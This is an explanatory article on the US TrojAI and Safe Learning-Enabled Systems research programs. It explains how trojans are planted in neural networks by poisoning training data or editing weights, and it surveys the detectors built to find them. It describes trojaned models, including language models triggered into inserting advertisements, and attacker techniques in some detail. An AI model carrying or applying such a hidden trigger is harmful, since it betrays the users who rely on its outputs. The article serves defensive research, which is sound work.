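# IARPA TrojAI and NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems: two US federal research programs on hidden behavior in AI models

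## What are TrojAI and Safe Learning-Enabled Systems?

TrojAI (short for Trojans in Artificial Intelligence) and Safe Learning-Enabled Systems are US government programs that paid outside researchers to study AI models that pass their tests and later misbehave. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in 2019 and issued its final report in January 2026. TrojAI covered sabotage, in which someone deliberately hides a harmful behavior in a model. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds research mostly at universities, opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in February 2023 with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures. That program covered systems that turn out to be unsafe even though nobody tampered with them.

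### How a trojan gets into a model

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. To build a model that recognizes traffic signs, they collect photographs, label them correctly, and run a training program. The program feeds a photograph through the network, compares the answer with the label, and adjusts the weights so that the answer is slightly closer next time. After many rounds, the weights capture whatever patterns in the photographs predict the labels, and those patterns alone determine what the model classifies as a stop sign.

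An attacker can exploit this. Route Fifty's *Identifying Trojans in AI* (2019) gives the example of a model that learns from hundreds of labeled pictures of stop signs and speed limit signs. An adversary adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow sticky notes on them, labeled as 35 mph speed limits. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), which opened the program to applicants, uses the same example with yellow squares. The training program cannot distinguish false labels from true ones. Because "stop sign with a yellow square means speed limit" predicts the labels, the weights come to encode it along with the correct patterns. Once a carmaker has put the model into a self-driving car, the attacker can make the car drive through an intersection by putting a sticky note on the stop sign.

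A trojan, or backdoor, is a behavior of this kind that someone has deliberately planted in a model. It stays dormant until its trigger, a pattern, phrase or feature such as the yellow square, appears in the input. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If an attacker puts notes on 200 stop signs and the model takes 190 of them for speed limits, the rate is 95%. The U.S. Army Research Office distinguished trojans from general data poisoning, where an adversary corrupts the training data just to make a model worse overall. A trojaned model has to perform well on inputs without the trigger, or its users would get suspicious.

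A trigger can be a marking near the object the model is meant to detect. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which helped run TrojAI's tests, describes a model that fails to detect a plane because it is parked next to a red X. A trigger can also be something ordinary that the attacker expects to be present at the right moment. IARPA's program page, *TrojAI*, gives the example of a model that sorts soldiers from civilians by their fatigues but treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian. Some triggers are combinations of objects. In an account from AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association, the sticky note misleads the model on a stop sign but probably does nothing on a yield sign.

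The attacker may not need much bad data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, cites attacks that succeeded by corrupting as little as 0.005% of the training data, or 50 examples in a million. Instead of mislabeling data, an attacker with access to the finished model can edit the weights directly or build the trojan into the structure of the network.

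Guarding the training data, the obvious defense against trojans, is impractical for many users. The U.S. Army Research Office pointed to crowdsourced collections of around a billion items, which no one can realistically clean. Developers also often adjust someone else's published model slightly for a new use (transfer learning), and a trojan can survive the adjustment. Other users buy a finished model from a vendor and never see the training. IARPA therefore set TrojAI the narrower problem of determining whether a complete model that the user already has is safe to deploy.

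### Why ordinary tests miss it

The usual way to check a model is to run it on new examples and count the correct answers. This is black-box testing, which judges a model only by its inputs and outputs. It works well for common errors but can miss a trojan. Suppose a tester has 10,000 new photographs of signs, and only one shows a stop sign with a yellow note. The trojan can lower the model's accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice among its normal mistakes.

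Rare faults are hard to find by running more random tests. If a fault appears on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* randomly drawn inputs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3/*p* inputs, or about 3 million for a one-in-a-million fault. With a trojan, the attacker can also influence *p*. A sensible attacker will choose a trigger that rarely appears in normal use, and if it never appears, *p* is zero and no amount of random testing will find it.

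A tester could instead search for a trigger by pasting candidates onto ordinary photographs and checking whether the model's answer changes. Even a coarse grid of 100 positions, 1,000 colors, 50 shapes and 10 sizes gives 50 million candidates, and that covers only plain colored patches. The U.S. Army Research Office excluded this kind of brute-force search from TrojAI and planned test models with too many possible inputs and triggers for it to work. It allowed searches that use clues from the model to narrow down the candidates.

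The National Science Foundation (NSF) had a related concern about testing, but one that did not involve an attacker. NSF uses the term "learning-enabled system" for a system, such as a robot or a vehicle, that contains machine-learning components. In its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF argued that a fixed test set gives only limited assurance once such a system meets conditions nobody has tried. Besides crashes and plain errors, NSF was concerned about silent failures, in which a system can report high confidence about inputs unlike anything in its training data or competently pursue an objective its designers never intended. Although no attacker chose these conditions for their rarity, rare conditions are just as easy to leave out of a test set.

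### What looking inside would mean

A user who has the complete model can test its answers, read every weight, and record every intermediate result (the activations) while it runs. An inspector might compare a suspect model's weights with those of models known to be clean, use the internals to work backward toward an input that would flip the model's answer, or check whether some part of the network responds to yellow squares and little else. With methods like these, the inspector doesn't have to find the trigger by chance to detect the trojan. But the weights that carry the sticky-note rule are hard to identify, because they are unlabeled and mixed in with many that have legitimate uses.

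Interpretability is research that explains a model's behavior from its internal workings. NSF mentioned it in one sentence of a much wider call for proposals, writing that safety may in some cases require "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models" to find behavior that black-box testing would miss.

TrojAI was about the insides of models from the start, but only partly about interpretability. IARPA wanted software that takes in a model and returns the probability that the model contains a trojan. Such a detector can be right without anyone understanding why. The U.S. Army Research Office ruled out methods in which a person studies an explanation of the model and then decides whether it contains a trojan, because the software had to run on its own. Tools for explanation and visualization were still welcome as aids to building detectors.

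### Two ways of paying for research

Each IARPA program is led by a program manager who serves a limited term. IARPA's *Our Program Managers* says the manager identifies the goals, works out the tests, sets the milestones, and manages the money and procurement. The manager then looks for teams that can do the work. Jeff Alstott was TrojAI's first program manager, and Kristopher Reese, first author on the final report, held the position later. IARPA was already asking industry for help in December 2018, according to FedScoop's *Intelligence agency wants software to thwart AI trojan attacks* (2018). It met possible applicants in February 2019 and published the formal announcement in May.

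IARPA ran the competition with the Army Research Office. Applicants sent in short concept papers, a government panel ranked the papers, and only the applicants with the best-ranked papers could submit a full proposal. The research teams under contract, which IARPA calls performers, gave their software to a separate team, which ran it on models the performers had never seen. Funding for the second year depended on satisfactory performance. IARPA planned the program for two years and later expanded it, according to its article *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024). By its own account, IARPA passes research results to the intelligence agencies, which decide what to use. It does not deploy technology itself.

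NSF leaves much more to the researchers. It publishes a solicitation that describes a subject and sets deadlines, and applicants propose their own projects. An NSF program officer reads each proposal and usually sends it to three to ten outside experts. These reviewers judge whether the work would advance knowledge and benefit society, and for this program they also judged the plan for establishing that the system is safe. The program officer weighs their advice and makes a recommendation, a division director acts on it, and a grants officer commits the money. The philanthropies could observe the reviews, but NSF made the decisions.

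The two programs differ less in their legal instruments than in who defines the problem. TrojAI's announcement allowed for procurement contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. A procurement contract buys something for the government's direct use, while a grant supports a public purpose and leaves the recipient largely alone. A cooperative agreement is like a grant, except that the government stays closely involved. TrojAI's teams all faced the same tests, so their results are comparable. Each NSF project came with its own definition of safety and its own plan for checking it, and there is no common score to rank them by.

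The national strategic plans for AI research, issued in 2016, 2019 and 2023, set out the main research challenges to coordinate and focus federal spending. Federal officials write the plans. For the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a White House-led committee of senior officials, drew on a writing team from more than a dozen federal bodies.

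### The basic facts

Public funding figures are clearer for NSF's program than for IARPA's. NSF expected to spend $20 million over two fiscal years, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program. The first round of awards totaled $10.9 million for 11 projects, as listed in the National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*. For TrojAI, the Army Research Office told applicants that the program could support, across all awards, 8 to 10 faculty members or industry researchers at a fifth of their time, and 16 to 20 graduate students and postdocs a year. That is a small headcount, but the figures predate the program's expansion.

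| | TrojAI | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agency | IARPA, with the Army Research Office | NSF, with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures |
| Dates | Announced May 2019; work began in 2020; extended in 2022; final report January 2026 | Solicitation February 2023; proposals due May 2023 and January 2024; grants of up to three or four years |
| Instrument | Contracts, grants and cooperative agreements, with shared tests | Standard grants after peer review |
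| Money | Described in 2019 by staffing: 8–10 part-time senior researchers, 16–20 students and postdocs a year | $20 million expected; $10.9 million in the first round |
| Recipients | Four lead organizations (ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International), with university partners | Universities; 11 projects in the first round |
| Target behavior | A planted behavior that a trigger activates | Unsafe behavior that arises without an attacker, especially in untested conditions |
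| Main output | Software to detect trojans and later to remove them; public datasets and a public leaderboard | Foundational research on designing safe systems and checking their safety |

Both programs reflected a distrust of ordinary testing, but they had little else in common. Three questions apply to both: what the agencies funded, what came of it, and whether the programs began with the national plans or with the agencies and the people who ran them.

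## What did IARPA pay for, and how did it test the results?

IARPA paid for automatic trojan detectors. A detector could examine what a buyer of the model would have: the network's layout and weights, the source code and the compiled program. It could also run the model, usually on a few ordinary inputs that came with it, but it never received an input containing the trigger.

### The terms of the announcement

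In its May 2019 announcement, the U.S. Army Research Office ruled out several easier approaches in addition to brute-force search and human judgment. A detector could not use the training data or training logs, compare the suspect model with a copy known to be clean, or depend on knowing how the attacker had planted the trojan. Inventing new attacks was outside the program, although the testers could adopt any attack published elsewhere.

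A detector also had a time limit of 24 hours to judge a whole test set on one machine with a single graphics processor. That left about 15 minutes for each of the 100 models in the first stage. IARPA expected later test sets to have 1,000 models, which would leave about a minute and a half for each. The detector had to judge each model separately, without using information from the others. This is realistic, since a buyer with one suspect model has no batch of similar ones to compare it with.

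The Army Research Office outlined six possible stages. In the first, the research teams would get 1,000 labeled example models, half of them trojaned. In a later stage, they would get only three, all clean. Other stages would cut the share of trojaned models to 2% or move from images to audio and text. The target in every stage was a score halfway between guessing and perfect, and the teams would advance together once they reached it.

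IARPA wanted the teams to collaborate rather than compete. It planned weekly calls and a shared chat workspace, and it wanted the teams to post their code publicly under a license that let anyone use it. The government chose proposals partly for how well they fitted together, so a team could win funding for a tool that found no trojans itself but helped the other teams' detectors.

### The teams and the money

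Reese and colleagues list the researchers behind each of the four lead organizations:

- ARM, the chip designer, worked with the University of California San Diego and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County.
- Peraton, a US defense and intelligence contractor, worked with Purdue University, Indiana University Bloomington and the University of Massachusetts.
- SRI International, a nonprofit research institute, worked with Boston University and Stony Brook University.
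- The International Computer Science Institute, a research institute in Berkeley, had two authors on the final report and no listed university partner.

Four other organizations built the test models and analyzed the detectors: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. NIST also ran the test server and the public leaderboard.

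No total cost for TrojAI appears to be public. The closest thing to a contract value is in Sled AI's *$4,009,042 from Department of Defense to PERATON LABS INC*, a commercial copy of a federal award record that covers work on "Project ILLIAD" from July 2020 to December 2024. The record does not contain the name TrojAI, but the connection is a fairly safe inference because the contractor and dates fit, the award number begins with the same Army contracting code as the TrojAI announcement, and the *Iliad* is an epic about the Trojan War. No comparable figures are available for the other three teams or for the testing.

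### One round, step by step

The program ran as a series of challenge rounds, each of which tested detectors on a hidden set of clean and trojaned models of one kind. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* documents the first round, which is dated June 2020 and used traffic signs.

The testers first trained 1,200 networks of three standard designs to sort invented traffic signs into five classes. The training pictures showed the signs pasted onto photographs of roads, with varied weather, viewing angles, sizes and positions. About half of the models were trojaned. For each of these, the testers drew a polygon of 3 to 12 sides in a random color, put it on some of the training signs, and labeled those signs as the class the imaginary attacker wanted. The polygon covered roughly 6% or 20% of the sign. Both clean and trojaned models classified more than 99% of ordinary pictures correctly.

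NIST then released 1,000 of the models along with the answers, so that the teams could study them and train detectors. Each model came with 100 example pictures per class. NIST kept back 100 models as a test set and another 100 as a holdout set.

To enter, a team packed its detector into a container, a single file holding the program and all the software it needs, and shared it with NIST through Google Drive. NIST's server checked for new files about every ten minutes. It copied each container into a virtual machine (a simulated computer sealed off from the rest of the system), cut the network connection, ran the detector on the test models and posted the scores on a public web page. Teams could first test their containers for software faults on a smaller server, using two of the released models.

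NIST did not send the test models to the teams, although that would have been much simpler. Reese and colleagues point out that researchers with the models in front of them could have stepped in by hand, and IARPA wanted a detector that worked unattended. Testing the detectors this way took a good deal of software engineering, because research code often runs properly only when its author is there to fix it.

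The holdout set was meant to prevent another kind of misleading score. Teams could submit about every 12 hours and see the result each time. By keeping changes that improved its score, a team could fit its detector to the 100 test models without getting better at finding trojans in general. When the round ended, NIST therefore ran the successful detectors on the 100 holdout models. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) lists holdout scores for five submissions that had met the target on the test set. Three met it again, and the other two missed the target of 0.3465 with scores of 0.40 and 0.41. Their margins of error were about 0.12, so they might have passed on a different draw of 100 models. NIST then released the test and holdout sets.

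Because of a software bug, four of the released models and two of the test models were labeled "poisoned" but contained no trigger.

### From traffic signs to language models

After three more rounds of image classification, the testers moved to text in March 2021, with words or phrases as triggers. They trained models to judge whether a review was positive or negative, and later to pick out names, answer questions and summarize. In 2022 they added object detection, in which a model draws a box around each object it finds. A trigger could make the model omit a box, move one, mislabel one or draw one around nothing. In one test picture, a model found every zebra except the one with a patch on it.

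The first cybersecurity round, in December 2022, used models that sort PDF files into harmless and malicious. Later rounds covered Android apps, network traffic and Windows malware. In July 2023, TrojAI added reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The testers trained agents to cross a grid to a green square without stepping in lava, and a trojaned agent headed for the lava when the trigger appeared. At first the trigger was a change to the numbers the agent received as its view of the grid. A real attacker could seldom tamper with the signal between a sensor and a neural network, so in the next round the trigger was a cross-shaped pattern of lava squares, which could occur on the grid by chance.

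TrojAI added large language models last, in April 2024. Meta had released the Llama models in 2023, giving the testers weights they could download and alter.

Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models in the program's datasets, about half of them trojaned. Their list breaks down as follows.

| Kind of model | Datasets | Dates | Models | What a trojan could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image classification | 6 | June 2020 – June 2024 | 6,790 | Give a sign the wrong label |
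| Single-purpose language models | 6 | March 2021 – August 2023 | 6,882 | Give the wrong answer about a text |
| Object detection | 2 | August 2022 – February 2023 | 918 | Miss, move, mislabel or invent an object |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | December 2022 – December 2024 | 2,568 | Misjudge a file or network traffic |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | July 2023 – October 2024 | 1,912 | Steer toward a hazard or the wrong goal |
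| Large language models | 3 | April – October 2024 | 194 | Produce a planted response |

Large language models make up 1% of the collection by number and a quarter by file size. The April 2024 round had 12 models for training detectors and 12 for testing them, compared with 1,656 and 504 in the first sentiment round. A score from 12 models is rough. If six are trojaned and six are clean, there are only 36 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model to compare, and misjudging one model can affect six of those pairs.

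That round was also flawed because the models learned the fixed phrases and responses that the testers had planted too well. Given the word "mercury", a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the other two words unprompted. The testers therefore planted a change in behavior instead of a fixed response for the October 2024 rounds. When the trigger appeared, one such model answered the question correctly and then moved into an advertisement for a fictional product, often one that the testers had not written.

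How the testers made a model also affected how hard its trojan was to find. They preferred to train each network from scratch, with different random starting weights, so that even two clean models had little in common internally. This was too expensive for large language models and some of the object detectors, so for those they adjusted a published model. A trojan detector could then look for odd changes by comparing the weights with those of the original, which made detection significantly easier. But a real attacker might also work this way, downloading a popular model, planting a trojan and uploading the result under a similar name.

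False alarms were a persistent problem. A clean model may perform poorly on one class or have a weak spot that a well-chosen patch exploits, and detectors can flag either as a trojan. The testers tried to train such weaknesses out. Program adviser Kulp-McDowall announced that the third round varied the training method to see whether it affected detection, and also announced the addition of margins of error and running times to the leaderboard.

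The rounds departed from the 2019 sketch by including no audio datasets and by trojaning about half the models across the program, whereas the Army Research Office had proposed sets in which 2% were trojaned. The teams did get fewer examples to learn from over time, in some cases only one clean model and one trojaned model.

IARPA extended the program in 2022, adding more kinds of models and a second goal, mitigation, which means removing or disabling a trojan while keeping the model useful. The reason for the new goal was largely practical, since the owner of an expensive model flagged by a detector otherwise has little choice but to discard it. Boston University's *IARPA TrojAI Phase 2* (2022) reported in October 2022 that IARPA had selected the university's team with SRI and Stony Brook for the new phase. The first mitigation round, for image classifiers, came in June 2024, and one for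 language models followed in October.

Anyone could download the datasets, and outside teams could enter the same rounds as the funded teams if they registered with a contact at their institution. Reese and colleagues write that other researchers were less involved than they had hoped. The released models may still be the most reusable thing IARPA paid for, since new detectors can be tested on the same models as old ones.

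### How the scores work

The first official score was cross-entropy, also called log loss. Let *y* be 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one, and let *p* be the detector's stated probability of a trojan. The penalty for that model is

−[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)],

and the score is the average penalty over all the models, so lower is better. Only one of the two terms counts for any given model. The penalty is in effect the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the truth. It is 0 for a detector that is certain and right, and infinite for one that is certain and wrong.

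If half the models are trojaned, a detector that always answers 0.5 scores ln 2, or 0.693. The target was half that, about 0.347. A detector that assigned 71% probability to the right answer for every model would just about reach it. For a set with 2% trojaned models, always answering 0.02 scores 0.098, so the target was 0.049.

Cross-entropy rewards a detector for accurate probabilities, which are useful to someone deciding whether to deploy a model. But one very confident mistake can outweigh the detector's results on all the other models. ROC-AUC, which IARPA later made its main score, depends only on the order of the probabilities. It is the share of all possible pairs of one trojaned and one clean model in which the detector gave the trojaned model the higher probability of being trojaned, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering scores 1.0.

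Suppose that models A and B are trojaned, C and D are clean, and three detectors judge them.

| | Cautious detector | Overconfident detector | Overconfident detector, capped at 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (trojaned) | 0.9 | 0.9999 | 0.9 |
| B (trojaned) | 0.6 | 0.9995 | 0.9 |
| C (clean) | 0.4 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| D (clean) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.31 | 1.75 | 0.65 |
| ROC-AUC | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

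The cautious and overconfident detectors rank the models in the same order, with both trojaned models above both clean ones, so both have a perfect ROC-AUC. But the overconfident detector gave clean model C a 99.9% chance of being trojaned. The penalty for that answer is −ln(0.001), or 6.9, which raises the detector's average penalty over the four models to 1.75, far worse than the 0.693 for guessing.

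The last column shows a trick the teams soon learned. Capping the detector's probabilities at 0.9 lowers the penalty for C to 2.3 and the cross-entropy to 0.65, but it makes the detector less informative, because it no longer separates C from A and B. Reese and colleagues report that early detectors' probabilities were often on the correct side of 0.5 but otherwise poor, and that the teams spent significant time adjusting them instead of improving detection.

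Larger test sets reduce the effect of a mistake but don't remove it. With 100 models, one answer that gives the truth a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ adds 0.345 to the average, which is nearly the whole target. If that answer also ranks the model wrongly, ROC-AUC falls too, but with 50 trojaned and 50 clean models, one misplaced model can lower it by at most 0.02. A bug in the first round mislabeled two test models. If NIST left them in the scoring, a detector that correctly gave each a 0.1% chance of a trojan would have had 0.14 added to its average.

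ROC-AUC measures how well a detector ranks models, but a user also needs a probability above which to reject one. For the overconfident detector, the only cutoff that works lies between 0.999 and 0.9995, which nobody could find without knowing which models were trojaned. ROC-AUC also does not account for how rare trojans are. If a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, 90% of its alarms are correct when half the models are trojaned, but only about 16% are correct when 2% are trojaned.

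Repair needed a different measure, because a mitigation program returns an altered model rather than a probability. NIST used a score named Fidelity:

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before),

where ASR is the attack success rate and accuracy is measured on inputs without the trigger. Suppose a repair cuts the attack success rate from 95% to 19% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%. It has removed 80% of the trojan's effect and kept 90% of the accuracy, so its Fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. Leaving the model alone scores 0. For a clean model the formula has no use, since there is no attack to reduce, so the leaderboard separately tracked how much damage a repair did to models that had nothing wrong with them.

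For language models, NIST replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which made Fidelity too high for badly damaged models. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that has lost all its knowledge still gets about 25% by guessing. If it started at 60% and no longer responds to the trigger, its Fidelity is 0.42. Similarly, in the October 2024 round, one team's repaired models averaged 25% on MMLU and still received a Fidelity of 0.30.

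## How can a trojan be found in a finished model?

The TrojAI teams tried many kinds of detector and settled on two main methods. In weight analysis, the detector computes statistics from a model's parameters without running it. In trigger inversion, the detector runs the model many times to search for an input pattern that would activate a trojan. Weight analysis is usually faster, but trigger inversion can produce a working trigger as evidence.

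### Turning weights into features

Planting a trojan changes a model's weights, often slightly and in many layers. Nobody knows beforehand what the changes will look like, so most weight-analysis detectors learn from examples. A team takes a large set of models labeled clean or trojaned, reduces each model to a list of numbers called features, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. To judge a new model, the detector computes the same features and runs the classifier on them.

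The simplest features are summary statistics. A network stores each layer's weights in one or more tensors, which are arrays of numbers. Reese and colleagues report that the International Computer Science Institute team computed the minimum, maximum, mean, median and spread of each tensor, along with measures of its overall size and the shape of its distribution. The team could also compute these statistics for each channel, a slice of a layer, because averaging over the whole layer can hide a change in one channel. It used standard classifiers that combine many small decision trees.

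The same team used eigenvalue analysis. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which stretches the input more in some directions than in others. The stretching factors (strictly, singular values) describe structure in the layer that averages don't. Many image models store their weights in four-dimensional tensors, so the detector first has to flatten these into matrices, and the factors depend on how it does so.

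*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that, in a TrojAI image round, the average size of a model's weights was no better than guessing at separating clean from trojaned models. Trojaned models might be expected to have larger weights, because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier that received the size of every tensor separately was right 64% of the time, so the sizes evidently contain some information about the trojan, but Huster and colleagues had no strong explanation for why.

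The University of California San Diego team found a trace that can be explained. The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each class. To score a class, the model multiplies the features from the previous layer by the weights in that row and adds up the results. In most common designs, those features are never negative. If a trigger can make the model classify any picture as a speed limit sign, the speed limit row has to give high scores to a much wider range of features than the other rows do, so positive weights build up in it.

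The team therefore added up each row and applied Dixon's Q test to the sums. The test divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbor by the full range. If nine rows have sums from 1.8 to 2.5 and the tenth has a sum of 4.5, Q is (4.5 − 2.5)/(4.5 − 1.8), or 0.74, which would be very unusual for ten ordinary values. The test works on a single model, although labeled models help set the threshold. It is designed for trojans that work on inputs of every class.

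Huster and colleagues, most of them at Peraton, went further and used the weights themselves as features. Their detector is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*T* + *b*)),

where *T* is the list of a model's weights, *w* the list of coefficients and *b* a constant. Training sets *w* and *b*. The difficulty is that a model can have hundreds of millions of weights, while the TrojAI rounds in the study had at most 288 labeled models. With so many weights, some will separate the clean models from the trojaned ones by luck. The team dealt with this in steps:

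1. Group the models by architecture, so that each has the same layers with the same dimensions.
2. Divide each tensor by its standard deviation to put all models on the same scale. If all the models started as copies of one published model, also subtract that model's tensors, so that mainly the changes remain.
3. Train a small classifier on each tensor alone, test it on models held out from training, and keep the 25 tensors that do best.
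4. Treat each remaining weight as a detector by itself, compute its ROC-AUC, and keep the 1,000 weights whose scores are farthest from 0.5. A score of 0.1 is as useful as 0.9, since it only means that trojaned models have lower values.
5. Train the logistic regression on those 1,000 weights, with a penalty on large coefficients.

The third step keeps large tensors from crowding out small ones. In a language model, a normalization layer with 64 weights may be more informative than a table of word representations with 20 million.

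### Why the weights sometimes need sorting

Comparing weights across models only makes sense if weights in the same position play the same role in each model. Often they don't, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary.

A tiny network might have one input *x* and two neurons. The first neuron computes max(0, 2*x*), the second computes max(0, −*x*), and the output is 3 times the first plus 5 times the second. The first layer's weights are (2, −1) and the second layer's are (3, 5). Swapping the two neurons changes the weights to (−1, 2) and (5, 3), but the output stays the same for every *x*. Training from random starting weights is equally likely to produce either order. A layer with 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders.

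Huster and colleagues solved this by sorting the numbers in each tensor from smallest to largest. Both versions of the tiny network then give (−1, 2) and (3, 5). In a real model, the 500th feature of a tensor becomes its 500th smallest weight, which means the same thing in every model of that design.

Sorting also loses information. A network with weights (2, −1) and (5, 3) gives the same sorted lists, but at *x* = 1 its output is 10 instead of 6. The effect on detection depends on how the developers made the models. For digit classifiers trained from random weights, sorting raised the detector's ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. For one TrojAI image design whose models all came from the same published model, sorting lowered it from 1.0 to 0.80. Models with a common origin probably keep most of their neurons in the same places, so sorting scrambles positions that were already comparable.

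SRI International took a more general approach and built classifiers whose answers cannot depend on the order. A smooth function of *N* weights can be written as a constant, plus a term for each weight, plus a term for each pair of weights, and so on. If reordering the weights must never change the result, all the single-weight terms need the same coefficient. The pair terms can have only two coefficients, one for a weight times itself and one for a product of two different weights. The function therefore has the form

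*f* = *a* + *b* Σ*xᵢ* + *c* Σ*xᵢ*² + *d* (Σ*xᵢ*)² + …

With this restriction, a function with terms up to pairs of weights needs four coefficients, however many weights there are. Without it, the function would need *N*² + *N* + 1 coefficients for *N* weights, or about a million for a thousand weights. With fewer coefficients, the classifier can learn from fewer example models.

SRI stacked layers of this kind into a deep network, but ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights did not fit in the memory of a 24-gigabyte graphics processor. The team therefore used raw weights only for the small PDF malware models, and for the others gave the network histograms of the weights and eigenvalues.

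### Working backward to a trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) set out the standard form of trigger inversion before TrojAI's first round. To make a clean model classify every other sign as a speed limit sign, an attacker has to change much of each picture. In the trojaned model from the sticky-note example, adding a yellow square is enough, so the smallest change that sends every picture to the attacker's class can be no larger than this trigger. Neural Cleanse estimates the smallest such change for each class and checks whether one class needs a far smaller change than the others.

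A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern Δ gives a color for every pixel, and the mask *m* gives a number from 0 to 1 for every pixel, which is the share of the original color that the pattern replaces. Adding the trigger to a picture *x* gives

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·Δ.

A pixel with brightness 0.2, a pattern value of 1.0 and a mask value of 0.5 ends up at 0.6. For each class *t*, the detector then looks for the mask and pattern that minimize

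loss(*t*, *f*(*x*′)) + λ|*m*|

over a set of clean pictures. Here *f*(*x*′) is the model's answer, and the loss is large when that answer is not *t*. The size of the mask, |*m*|, is the sum of its values, which equals the number of replaced pixels if every value is 0 or 1. The number λ sets how much weight the search gives to keeping the trigger small. Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the trigger worked on more than 99% of the pictures.

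The search resembles ordinary training, but with the model's weights fixed. The detector computes how a slight change to each mask and pattern value would affect the total, moves all the values a little in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats. This procedure, called gradient descent, requires values that can change slightly, so the mask can take values between 0 and 1 rather than only marking each pixel as replaced or left alone.

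Suppose a detector does this for a model with ten classes of road sign and finds the following triggers.

| Class | Size of smallest trigger found | Distance from median (96) | Anomaly index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 mph limit | 14 | 82 | 4.8 |
| One way | 78 | 18 | 1.1 |
| Yield | 85 | 11 | 0.6 |
| School crossing | 90 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Roundabout | 94 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Stop | 98 | 2 | 0.1 |
| No entry | 103 | 7 | 0.4 |
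| Keep right | 108 | 12 | 0.7 |
| Merge | 115 | 19 | 1.1 |
| Railroad crossing | 140 | 44 | 2.6 |

The median size is 96, halfway between the fifth and sixth values. The median of the ten distances in the third column is 11.5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 17.05, which estimates the standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. Dividing each distance by 17.05 gives the anomaly index for that class. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median, so it flags the 35 mph class. It does not flag the railroad crossing class, because an unusually large trigger only means that the class is hard to reach.

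Medians are useful because the trojan barely affects them. If the index used the mean and standard deviation instead, the tiny trigger would itself inflate the estimate of normal variation, and the index for the 35 mph class would drop to about 2.5.

The threshold of 2 is fairly loose. If trigger sizes in clean models followed a bell curve, about one in five clean models with ten classes would have a class past the threshold by chance. All the clean models that Wang and colleagues tested stayed below it, but in a trojaned face recognition model with 1,283 classes, the method flagged 23 other classes along with the trojan's target class.

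The trigger the search recovers may not look like the attacker's. In a digit classifier whose trigger was a 16-pixel white square, the recovered trigger had a size of 12 and appeared in the same corner. In two face recognition models whose triggers the attacker had designed around particular neurons, the recovered triggers were much smaller than the originals and in different places. They still activated the trojan, so they would be good evidence that the model is unsafe, but they would not reliably reveal the trigger the attacker would use.

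Searching for a trigger for every class can be slow. Searching the 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, and larger models could take up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping each search early and finishing it only for the 100 most suspicious classes and a random 100 for comparison. K-Arm, which Purdue University developed for TrojAI, works on one class at a time. It usually chooses the class whose trigger is small or shrinking quickly, with some randomness so that other classes get another chance. K-Arm took 62% to 99% less time than two earlier methods that searched every class.

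Ex-Ray, from the same group, aims to reduce false alarms from weak spots in clean models. It compares the neurons that the recovered trigger affects with those that distinguish genuine pictures of the two classes. If they largely match, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural. A search for a small mask will miss photo filters used as triggers, because they change the whole picture. UNICORN, a later method, also searches for a transformation of the picture in which the trigger becomes a simple replacement.

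### TopoTrigger and compact patches

Even with a penalty on size, the recovered trigger can be a scatter of isolated pixels that no attacker would use. The search often finds such scatters in clean models too. *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced TopoTrigger, which also favors triggers that form one connected patch. The work came from Stony Brook University and SRI, with IARPA funding.

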